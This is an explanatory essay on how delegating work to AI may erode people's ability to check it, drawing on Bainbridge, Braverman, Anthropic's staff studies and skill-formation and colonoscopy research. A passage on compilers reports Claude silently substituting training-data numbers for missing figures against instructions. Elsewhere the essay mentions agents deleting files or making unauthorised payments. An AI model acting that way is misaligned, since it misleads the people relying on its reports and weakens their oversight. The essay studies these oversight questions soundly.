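# The paradox of supervision: how delegating work to AI may erode the skills needed to check it

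## The argument and its origin in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The paradox of supervision is the claim that delegating work to AI erodes the skills needed to check it. The phrase comes from *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), a study in which Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, surveyed and interviewed its own engineers and researchers. According to the study, using Claude effectively requires supervision, and supervision requires "the very coding skills that may atrophy from AI overuse". One security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a gifted junior colleague might come up with. Seeing the problem took judgement and experience. The worry is that after several years of approving Claude's code and writing very little, the engineer may no longer notice such problems.

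Delegation here means giving a task to an AI system and judging the result instead of doing the task oneself. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. AI output contains errors that matter.
2. Catching those errors takes skill in the task.
3. People form and keep that skill by doing the task.
4. Delegation removes the doing.
5. No other practice, and no other checker, takes its place.

If all five hold, people who delegate get worse at catching the errors that matter.

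All five premises are empirical, and the conclusion fails if any one of them is false. AI output might become so dependable that nobody needs to check it. Programming languages are roughly in that position already. Two of Anthropic's staff compared Claude with the earlier move to higher-level languages, which handle a computer's memory automatically, and one of them noted that most engineers lost a deep understanding of memory as a result. The loss has done most of them little harm, because the languages handle memory well enough without supervision. Checking might also need less skill than doing the work, since anyone can run a program and see whether the chart comes out right. Reviewing might maintain people's skills, or they might practise without AI, as some Anthropic engineers already do. Tests or a second AI system might catch what the human reviewer misses.

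The premise about delegation is true by definition for any single delegated task, but how much practice a person loses overall is an open question. The staff estimate that nobody would have done about a quarter of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, so delegating that work takes away no practice.

The argument assumes only that somebody still has to tell good code from bad. One engineer objected that talk of getting rusty assumes coding will someday go back to the way it was, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

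### Bainbridge's control room

The argument is much older than AI coding tools. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) about process plants, where automatic controllers keep the process on target while human operators watch from a control room. According to Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had prompted calls to remove fallible operators from such systems. Bainbridge answered that automation leaves the operator in place with a worse job.

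A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything a machine can handle and leaves the operator the tasks nobody knows how to automate. Bainbridge called these "an arbitrary collection of tasks", which generally includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, while a novice's output swings back and forth around the target. This skill decays without use, especially the fine sense of how much to adjust and when. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore perform like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether odd readings come from a fault in the plant or from their own last clumsy correction. Operators also have to take over when something has already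 gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

Operators' knowledge of the plant also deteriorates without use. People retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often (Bainbridge's example is a school subject that someone passed an exam in and then forgot about), and they build it only by using it and finding out whether it worked. They mostly don't retain what they learn in a classroom unless they practice it. She also noted, importantly for AI, that the people monitoring the automated plants of her day were former manual operators. The plants were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later generations to have.

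The operator also needs a picture of the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build this picture, which consists more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. An operator who has to act the moment an alarm sounds hasn't had time to build it.

Monitoring an automated plant is no easier than taking over its controls. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

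Even an operator whose attention never lapsed would struggle to supervise an automated plant. The plant's owners installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then they ask the operator to check it, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more variables than a human can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear by what standard a human should accept or reject them.

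An operator who deals with alarms all day gets plenty of practice thinking about the process, but that practice declines as the system becomes more reliable. Bainbridge therefore wrote that perhaps "the final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge began the paper by defining an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected", and a paradox as a "seemingly absurd though perhaps really well-founded statement". By those definitions, Anthropic's case is an irony. A company gives its engineers a tool that works better when they supervise it well, and using the tool makes them worse supervisors. This doesn't sound absurd once one accepts that unused skills fade. Bainbridge's own paradox was closer to a contradiction, because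 automation hands the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is already running the process. Anthropic's claim is weaker because it describes a decline over time that may or may not happen.

Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works citing "Ironies of Automation" by late 2016 and argued that its ironies remained unresolved. As an accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, Strauch had worked on cases that closely resembled the problems it describes. On one cruise ship, the captains entered unsuitable settings into an automatic navigation system and left the bridge. The second mate, who did not know about the settings, took manual control to correct what looked like a steering fault and sent the ship into wider and wider swings. The ship heeled 24 degrees, and 298 people were hurt. The accident closely matches Bainbridge's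 description of an inexperienced operator who takes over and sets the process oscillating, though it is clearer evidence of the harm from not understanding the system's state than of the harm from lost skill.

Strauch also reported that accidents in aviation, refining and nuclear power had become rarer since Bainbridge's paper appeared, even though the ironies remained unresolved. More reliable machines and better training were probably part of the reason. Strauch added that automation can hide weak skills a person had all along, so a poor performance with the automation off does not by itself show that the automation caused it.

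Writers on AI have since adopted Bainbridge's argument largely unchanged. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) draws the same implication as Bainbridge, that better machines can weaken oversight.

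### Where the comparison strains

The biggest difference between a control room and a code review is time. An operator may have only minutes or seconds to respond to a failing plant. An engineer can usually take the time to read a code change, test it, ask a colleague about it, and revert it if it breaks something. Bainbridge notes in her closing remarks that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, but do less well when time is short. Two steps of her argument are therefore much weaker for ordinary code review, because a reviewer doesn't need fast manual skills and can take an hour to build a current picture of the codebase if they lack one.

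The slower steps of Bainbridge's argument also apply to AI. Knowledge still fades or never forms, and the reviewer may still be checking a system that is better at the job. In some respects, reviewing AI work is harder than monitoring an industrial plant. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes this as a shift from supervising automated processes to evaluating AI-generated work. A plant has target values that a display can show, but, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, a long document or a piece of software often has no single correct answer to compare it with. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", whereas faulty code can pass its tests and stay in a product for months.

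Engineers also face time pressure again once AI systems act instead of drafting. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that delete files, expose private data or make unauthorised payments, and that work too fast for a person to review meaningfully. Some of this damage, such as a database leak, cannot be undone. The more freely a company lets agents act on live systems, the closer its engineers come to the position of Bainbridge's operators.

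A reviewer who finds mistakes every day gets practice at finding them, like the operator with frequent alarms, but loses that practice as the models improve and errors become rarer. In a summary of research on fading expertise, the Tuck School of Business at Dartmouth warns that when AI is generally reliable but inconsistent, people tend to disengage and pass its outputs along without scrutiny.

### Braverman and deskilling

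Recent writing on AI often uses "deskilling" to mean a person's loss of skill, but the word's older meaning, in labour studies, is redesigning a job so that it demands less skill. Harry Braverman started the modern debate about this kind of deskilling. His *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) attacked the view, orthodox at the time, that new technology requires ever more skilled workers. He argued that managers take the planning for themselves and split the rest of the work into simple operations, which Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, describe as the separation of conception from execution. Dividing the work saves money because the employer can pay for only the skill each step needs, whereas a worker who did every step would need enough skill for the hardest one. In a 1975 lecture, Braverman said that "the more complex the process becomes, the less the worker understands".

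Braverman did not blame machines themselves. A single machine now does all the steps of pin-making that Adam Smith's workers divided among themselves, and he thought its operators could learn the engineering behind it. Whether they do depends on how their employer organises the work.

The critics held that technology also raises the demand for skill. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, challenged the thesis's theory, evidence and method, with particular attention to the computerisation of clerical work. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, examined aggregate data. The share of professional and technical workers in the US workforce rose from 4% in 1900 to 16% in 2000, and studies with independent measures of skill almost universally found a modest upward trend. Economists have also consistently found that equipment and skilled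 workers complement each other. Braverman had anticipated some of this evidence, and objected that census-takers counted factory hands as semi-skilled merely because they worked with machinery, and gave farmers no credit for what they knew from experience. Adler accepted that these objections had some truth, but thought it took "a huge effort of imagination" to find overall deskilling in the figures.

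The paradox of supervision differs from Braverman's claim that jobs come to need less skill, so that less skilled workers can fill them. In the paradox, the job still needs the skill, but the worker loses it. If technology raises the skill a job demands, as the critics' evidence suggests, that counts against Braverman but makes the paradox worse, because reviewers need more of an ability they have fewer chances to exercise. According to *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (2025), a technology that leaves a task in place can lower or raise the skill the task requires, depending on whether the productivity gain is used to lower requirements or to increase output.

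Workers can lose skills, and jobs can come to require less skill, in the same workplace. Bainbridge used "deskilled" in the labour sense, for operators whose job had shrunk to monitoring and who insisted on high pay as the last symbol of their old status. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) applies the word to freelancers, arguing that generative AI changes the kinds of work clients offer them. If a company decided that anyone could approve Claude's code and hired accordingly, it would end up with weak reviewers even if none of its engineers had lost any skill.

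### Other reasons for missing an error

A reviewer who approves a change with a security hole in it may have lost the ability to spot such holes, which is skill loss, or may never have acquired it, having learned the trade with AI. The second case is usually called never-skilling, and it is the AI version of Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) locates the risk in apprenticeship, since the tasks beginners learn from are the ones most likely to go to AI agents first.

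A fully skilled reviewer can also miss a flaw. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss an event because the automation failed to report it. Automation bias is hard to separate from inattention, since a reviewer on the fortieth change of the afternoon may not be looking. The annotated bibliography in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) includes research that treats complacency as people giving less attention to whatever the automation handles.

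Testing how well a person does a task, or spots errors in it, with the AI switched off helps to tell these cases apart. One such test gives a reviewer a quiet hour and a file with known errors. If the reviewer finds them, they have the skill and missed the original error for some other reason. If not, they may have lost the skill or never had it, and only an earlier score from the same person can settle which. A lot of writing on the subject doesn't separate these problems. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, group skill atrophy, overreliance and reduced vigilance under one label, though a reviewer who approves a bad change at five in the afternoon but would have caught it at nine in the morning has lost no skill.

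### Fewer errors, weaker checkers

Even if checkers do get worse, results can get better. Take some invented numbers. An AI system gets 10% of its outputs wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. A later version gets only 2% wrong, and the reviewers, now out of practice, catch 40%. The share of outputs with a missed error is the error rate times the share of errors that reviewers don't catch:

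- Before: 10% × (1 − 0.8) = 2.0%
- After: 2% × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2%

Although the reviewers are half as good, fewer bad outputs get past them. *The generative paradox* (2026) calls the general pattern a "performance paradox", in which the joint product improves while the person's independent ability stagnates or declines. Strauch's combination of unresolved ironies and rarer accidents looks much the same. The World Economic Forum article says capability and oversight risk "rise together", but that doesn't follow if risk means the errors that get past reviewers.

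The gain is fragile, though, because the remaining errors may be more serious. On these figures, the average missed error needs to be only about 1.7 times as harmful as before (2.0 ÷ 1.2) to cancel the improvement. That is plausible if better models stop making easy mistakes first and still make the kind that the security engineer described. The error rate may also jump because of an unfamiliar type of task, a faulty update or an attack. Once it passes about 3.3%, reviewers who catch 40% of errors let through more than they did at the start. If it went back to 10%, missed errors would reach 6.0% of outputs, three times the original figure. The reviewers would also have had little recent practice, since with the better model they catch only 8 errors per thousand outputs, down from 80.

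## What surveys, interviews and usage records show

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August that year. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. They still checked a lot of what it produced. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work, though some may have taken this to mean delegating with no checking at all and others with light checking.

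The transcripts show that over a six-month period, staff gave Claude harder tasks and stepped in less often.

| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity (1 = basic edits, 5 = weeks or months of expert work) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of tool calls without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns | 6.2 | 4.1 |

Engineers may send an AI fewer messages and still check its work as much as before. A better model needs fewer corrections, and the transcript doesn't show an engineer reading the finished code in another window. But with fewer exchanges, the engineer sees less of how the result came about.

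Staff mostly delegated work that was easy to check. One engineer found Claude amazing wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". That limits the damage from fading skills, because easy checks need little skill. Staff said they kept high-level design for themselves, yet design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use between February and August. One engineer compared the growth in delegation to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and now for the daily commute, trusting it to compare all the options.

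### Staff disagreement

One engineer worried much more about supervising AI than about personal skills, and thought losing those skills would matter mainly because it would make AI harder to use safely. Others missed the learning that used to happen by accident. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but in the process is "building a model of how the system works". When Claude goes straight to the problem, the engineer misses out on knowledge of that particular system more than on general coding skill. A reviewer needs that knowledge to see that a harmless-looking change will break something elsewhere.

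A senior engineer was fairly relaxed about losing skills because they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, having learned it "the hard way". They thought it would have taken deliberate effort to keep improving if they had been earlier in their career. Some engineers now make a similar effort by occasionally doing a task by hand that they know Claude could do.

Other staff were unworried. One said that AI still made them think problems through and had sped up their learning in some areas. Another said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. A third was "for sure atrophying" but thought the skills could come back if needed. That last view is reasonable for someone who might have to write code again, since they would notice the need. But a reviewer who can no longer spot a certain kind of flaw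 won't notice the need to relearn.

### The comparison with compilers

Some staff suggested that Claude is the next step after higher-level languages. If so, perhaps nobody will need to read its code, just as very few programmers ever read the output of a compiler, the program that translates their code into the low-level instructions that programmers once wrote by hand.

But a compiler is more predictable than a language model. The rules of the programming language fix what the translated program has to do, so a programmer can reason about the source code and ignore the translation. A request in English leaves most decisions open, and the model may make them differently each time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. One had learned not to leave an agent completely unsupervised,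 because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and make a different one.

Compilers also tend to fail openly, for example by stopping with an error message when they can't find a file. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, once asked Claude to assemble data from several statistical agencies, and it couldn't access the figures from before 2019. According to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, McCrory said that Claude filled the gap with numbers from its training data without reporting the problem, despite repeated instructions not to hard-code numbers. McCrory thought a person might not catch this without the tacit knowledge to ask whether the results looked right.

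The comparison with compilers could still prove right if people could rely on a model's code without reading it, which would take a sufficiently dependable model or a sufficiently complete set of tests. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if the tests fully captured what the designer wanted, the team could treat the code as "a complete black box". People would then need the skill to write and judge the tests, which they could also lose by delegating that work. We can't predict from the history of compilers how dependable models will become.

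### Limits of the 2025 study

Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in its survey. Responses were not anonymous, and all respondents worked for the company that makes Claude. About half of them had replied to posts on internal message channels. The researchers also contacted 207 people directly, and the 31% who answered made up the other half. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. People with strong opinions about Claude, positive or negative, were probably more likely to take part. The 28% figure for the previous year is based on respondents' memories.

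The more important gap for the paradox is that the researchers didn't measure skill. They never gave engineers a file with known errors to check, let alone repeated the test a year later. Staff who feel their skills getting worse may be right, but people don't always judge such changes accurately. Anthropic itself cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. The study names the paradox of supervision and records that some engineers worry about it, but it doesn't show that anyone's supervision has got worse.

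### Anthropic in 2026

Delegation at the company has since gone much further. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. This is probably an underestimate, because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people.

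In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines. An engineer who spent as many hours reading code as before would have an eighth as much time for each line. The company reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

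One employee had written no code for about five months. This is good evidence that delegation can almost entirely replace writing code oneself, at least for one person, but it doesn't show how well that person now reviews code. Another employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bainbridge's operator is in a similar position when he has to take over without a current picture of the plant. Losing track of the work is different from losing skill, but catching up takes longer when there is eight times as much code to read.

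Anthropic also reports that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. Most of this decline probably reflects real improvement, since models have also become much better on independent tests. However, corrections would also become rarer if reviewers were missing more errors. Anthropic's success rate on open-ended tasks, which rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76%, doesn't fully distinguish between these explanations. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if Claude clearly did the job without needing corrections. An error that neither the engineer nor the judge noticed would not lower the rate.

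### Hiring experienced people

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed AI's effects on employment in Reason's podcast interview *Anthropic co-founder* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes him as telling Reason that the company is hiring more people with "lots and lots of experience", because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

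The Decoder's headline overstates what Clark said in the podcast conversation that The Transcript Desk transcribed. Clark described a "barbell" pattern, with more senior hires at one end and young people who already know the AI tools at the other. Some teams were hiring slightly fewer young people than before, and Clark said there was a real question about how to keep up early-career hiring.

If experience is worth more when AI does the routine work, the industry needs to keep producing experienced engineers. Today's senior engineers developed their intuition by writing and debugging code themselves. One company can rely for a long time on hiring people trained mostly elsewhere, but a whole industry can't. Bainbridge made the same point about plants that relied on former manual operators. The next generation is at risk of never-skilling, which means not acquiring the skills in the first place,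 even if senior engineers forget nothing. Informal teaching may be declining too. A senior engineer in the 2025 study was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

Anthropic has changed what it looks for in candidates. McCrory said that economists applying for jobs used to do data work live in tests, which now increasingly assess whether they can direct a model and judge the quality of its work. These tests select people who can already supervise a model but don't teach them how to do it.

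### How much expertise supervision takes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) bears on the premise that catching errors takes skill in the task. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating applies to the task, not the person's job. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong.

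A session was a "verified success" if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 4% of novices' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 15% of experts'. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, and users from the same broad type of occupation.

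Experts were more than twice as likely as novices to succeed overall, and nearly four times as likely once a session was in trouble. The wider gap in troubled sessions supports the paradox, because supervision matters when a failing session has to be recovered.

Anthropic's engineers worried about losing coding skills, but a coding background made little difference in sessions that produced code. People in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Knowing the problem mattered more than knowing how to program. This narrows the paradox, because an accountant can let Claude write all the Python and would be in trouble only after delegating the accounting as well.

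People also gained most of the benefit by the time they reached the intermediate level. On these numbers, an expert who slipped back to intermediate through lack of practice would lose only a few percentage points. The serious problem is never getting past novice, so never-skilling again looks worse than skill loss.

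## What experiments and field studies show about lost skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran the randomized trial that comes closest to testing the paradox. They gave 52 developers two short tasks in Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half worked with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if they asked. The other half had only web search and the instructions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

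Developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research was done. The paper also gives this 17-point gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%. The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010), a sizeable effect for one session. Developers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, partly because some spent up to 11 of their 35 minutes composing questions, and that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.391).

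The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score, but they have a plausible explanation for the gap. Developers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while those with AI typically ran into one. Some errors were specific to Trio, such as starting an operation without telling the program to wait for it, and fixing them meant learning how Trio works. This supports the premise that people form skill by doing the task, including the annoying parts.

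The newsletter Engineer's Codex objected that the quiz left out code writing, where AI helps most, and tested what the group without AI had practised more. That would be a good objection to a claim about general programming ability, but it matters less for supervision, because someone checking an AI's code needs to read and debug it more than write it. It is harder to answer the newsletter's other objection, that the quiz came straight after a 35-minute exercise and nobody retested the developers a week or a month later.

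The trial therefore shows never-skilling within about an hour. It can't show experts losing a skill, because no participant knew Trio beforehand. The effect also appeared among experienced programmers. Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. A senior engineer who lets an AI handle every unfamiliar library may never learn any of them.

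### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 developers with AI into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | Developers | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
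| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve developers who used the assistant to understand Trio averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers who had no AI. The twelve who left the thinking to it averaged about 33%.

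The developers chose their own way of working, so these results don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Someone who already understands this style of programming may ask better questions and would have done well on the quiz anyway. The developers who kept asking the AI to fix their code scored lowest and also took longest, so they may have been struggling from the start. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people's scores.

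### Answers or hints

To find out whether the way people use AI makes the difference, researchers have to assign it at random. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarizes a 2025 trial in which Bastani and colleagues did this with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but then 17% worse on an exam without it. (The 17% is relative, unlike the 17 percentage points in the Trio trial.) Other students used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than those of students without AI.

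*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a similar result. It tested an assistant with added feedback meant to help people decide what to hand over, and people who used it later scored close to a group that had never had AI. Good design seems able to prevent most of the harm in these experiments, but neither shows people ending up more capable than they would have been without AI.

In one trial, Contractor and Reyes found that students with access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and kept most of the gain a week later. With the AI available, these students spent less time drafting text and more time reading and searching for information. The AI seems to have freed up time for the part of the work that taught them something, which is the part the AI took over in the Trio trial. Students who had the AI generate text for them improved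 their essays at first, but the improvement disappeared once they no longer had the AI.

Several other experiments found harm. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three trials by Liu and colleagues in which people lost their AI assistant without warning. They then solved 57% of a set of fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had an assistant, and they gave up more often. Fan notes that the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. If this holds outside the laboratory, people will keep delegating more as AI gets cheaper and quicker to use, even if they would rather keep their skills.

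Most of these tests came within minutes or days, but the harm can last longer. Barcaui, whose trial Fan also covers, gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one.

Nearly all these participants were learning something new. At work, people who are still learning also have the most to gain from AI in the short run. Shen and Tamkin cite studies of call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing in which the least experienced or least skilled workers tended to benefit most. In the call-centre study, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an AI assistant raised the number of issues workers resolved by 15% on average. Employers therefore have good reason to give AI to the people who still need practice.

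### Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence on experienced people comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. On some days it was off, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

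In the three months before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other explanations are harder to exclude, because the study compares two periods and has no group of doctors who never got the AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The effect remained after adjusting for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,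 thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways, and adds that the paper doesn't make clear how patients ended up in the group without AI.

The doctors were also much busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 colonoscopies, up from 795, counting those with and without AI. A doctor in a hurry will miss adenomas they would have found on a quieter day, but the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out.

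A lesser-known figure from the study also suggests that lost skill was not the only factor. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. The difference could be chance. But the system usually raises detection, so different patients or heavier workloads may have lowered it throughout the second period, whether or not the AI was on. The same pattern would appear if the doctors had become careless throughout that period.

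Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean, in which unusually high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The five women in the study went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy didn't change. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find this hard to reconcile with skill loss, though advanced adenomas are rare enough that a study of this size could miss a modest decline.

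Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without it. That is a change in effort, and a doctor could presumably reverse it by concentrating. The researchers also argue, to rule out other trends over time, that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. But this is equally a reason to doubt that three months of AI use reduced those skills.

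In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors who use AI might practise spotting growths less and pay more attention to other tasks, such as checking that they see the whole bowel lining. They considered this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish team replied to this and other letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

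### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting decline. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

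| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Some of them did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and after adjustment for differences between doctors, their final detection rate was about the same as their first. There was no clear sign that using AI had improved or weakened their own skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a small decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. However, the two studies count different things, and the Norwegian study would not detect a decline limited to spotting growths under 5 mm.

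Pedersen and colleagues think both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the decline may be temporary. If so, it looks more like a lapse in attention than a lost skill.

A Japanese study makes that reconciliation less convincing. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half the examination rooms of one centre and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Detection without AI didn't decline, even though AI remained in use in the other rooms, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas kept improving. The study wasn't randomized, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, pointed out that the team included developers of the AI system. Doctors may also have improved for reasons unrelated to AI, which could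 hide some harm.

Overall, the evidence that AI erodes experienced doctors' skills is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such erosion in only one study, the Polish one. There is also a counterexample to the concern about trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) concluded that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but it compared only six doctors.

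### Pilots and accountants

Older kinds of automation have been in use long enough for slower losses of skill to show. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, Casner and colleagues found in a 2014 study that automation had left airline pilots' manual skills largely intact. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. However, the Polish team, replying to its critics, cites a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has weakened manual flying.

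Bainbridge worried about the loss of both manual and cognitive skills. Casner's result is worrying for people who check AI, because their job involves no manual skill and consists almost entirely of diagnosing problems and deciding how to respond.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated accounting system for more than a decade. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that when the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a much clearer case of skill loss than the Polish one, and the accountants had gone without practice for years rather than months. No one has used today's AI systems for that long, so the absence of a similar finding about them isn't very reassuring.

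### Catching the AI's mistakes

The paradox implies that people will miss more of an AI's errors, but most of these studies measured how well people do a task themselves. The debugging questions in the Trio trial come closest to testing that implication, since developers had to find faults in code, though not in code that an AI had written for them.

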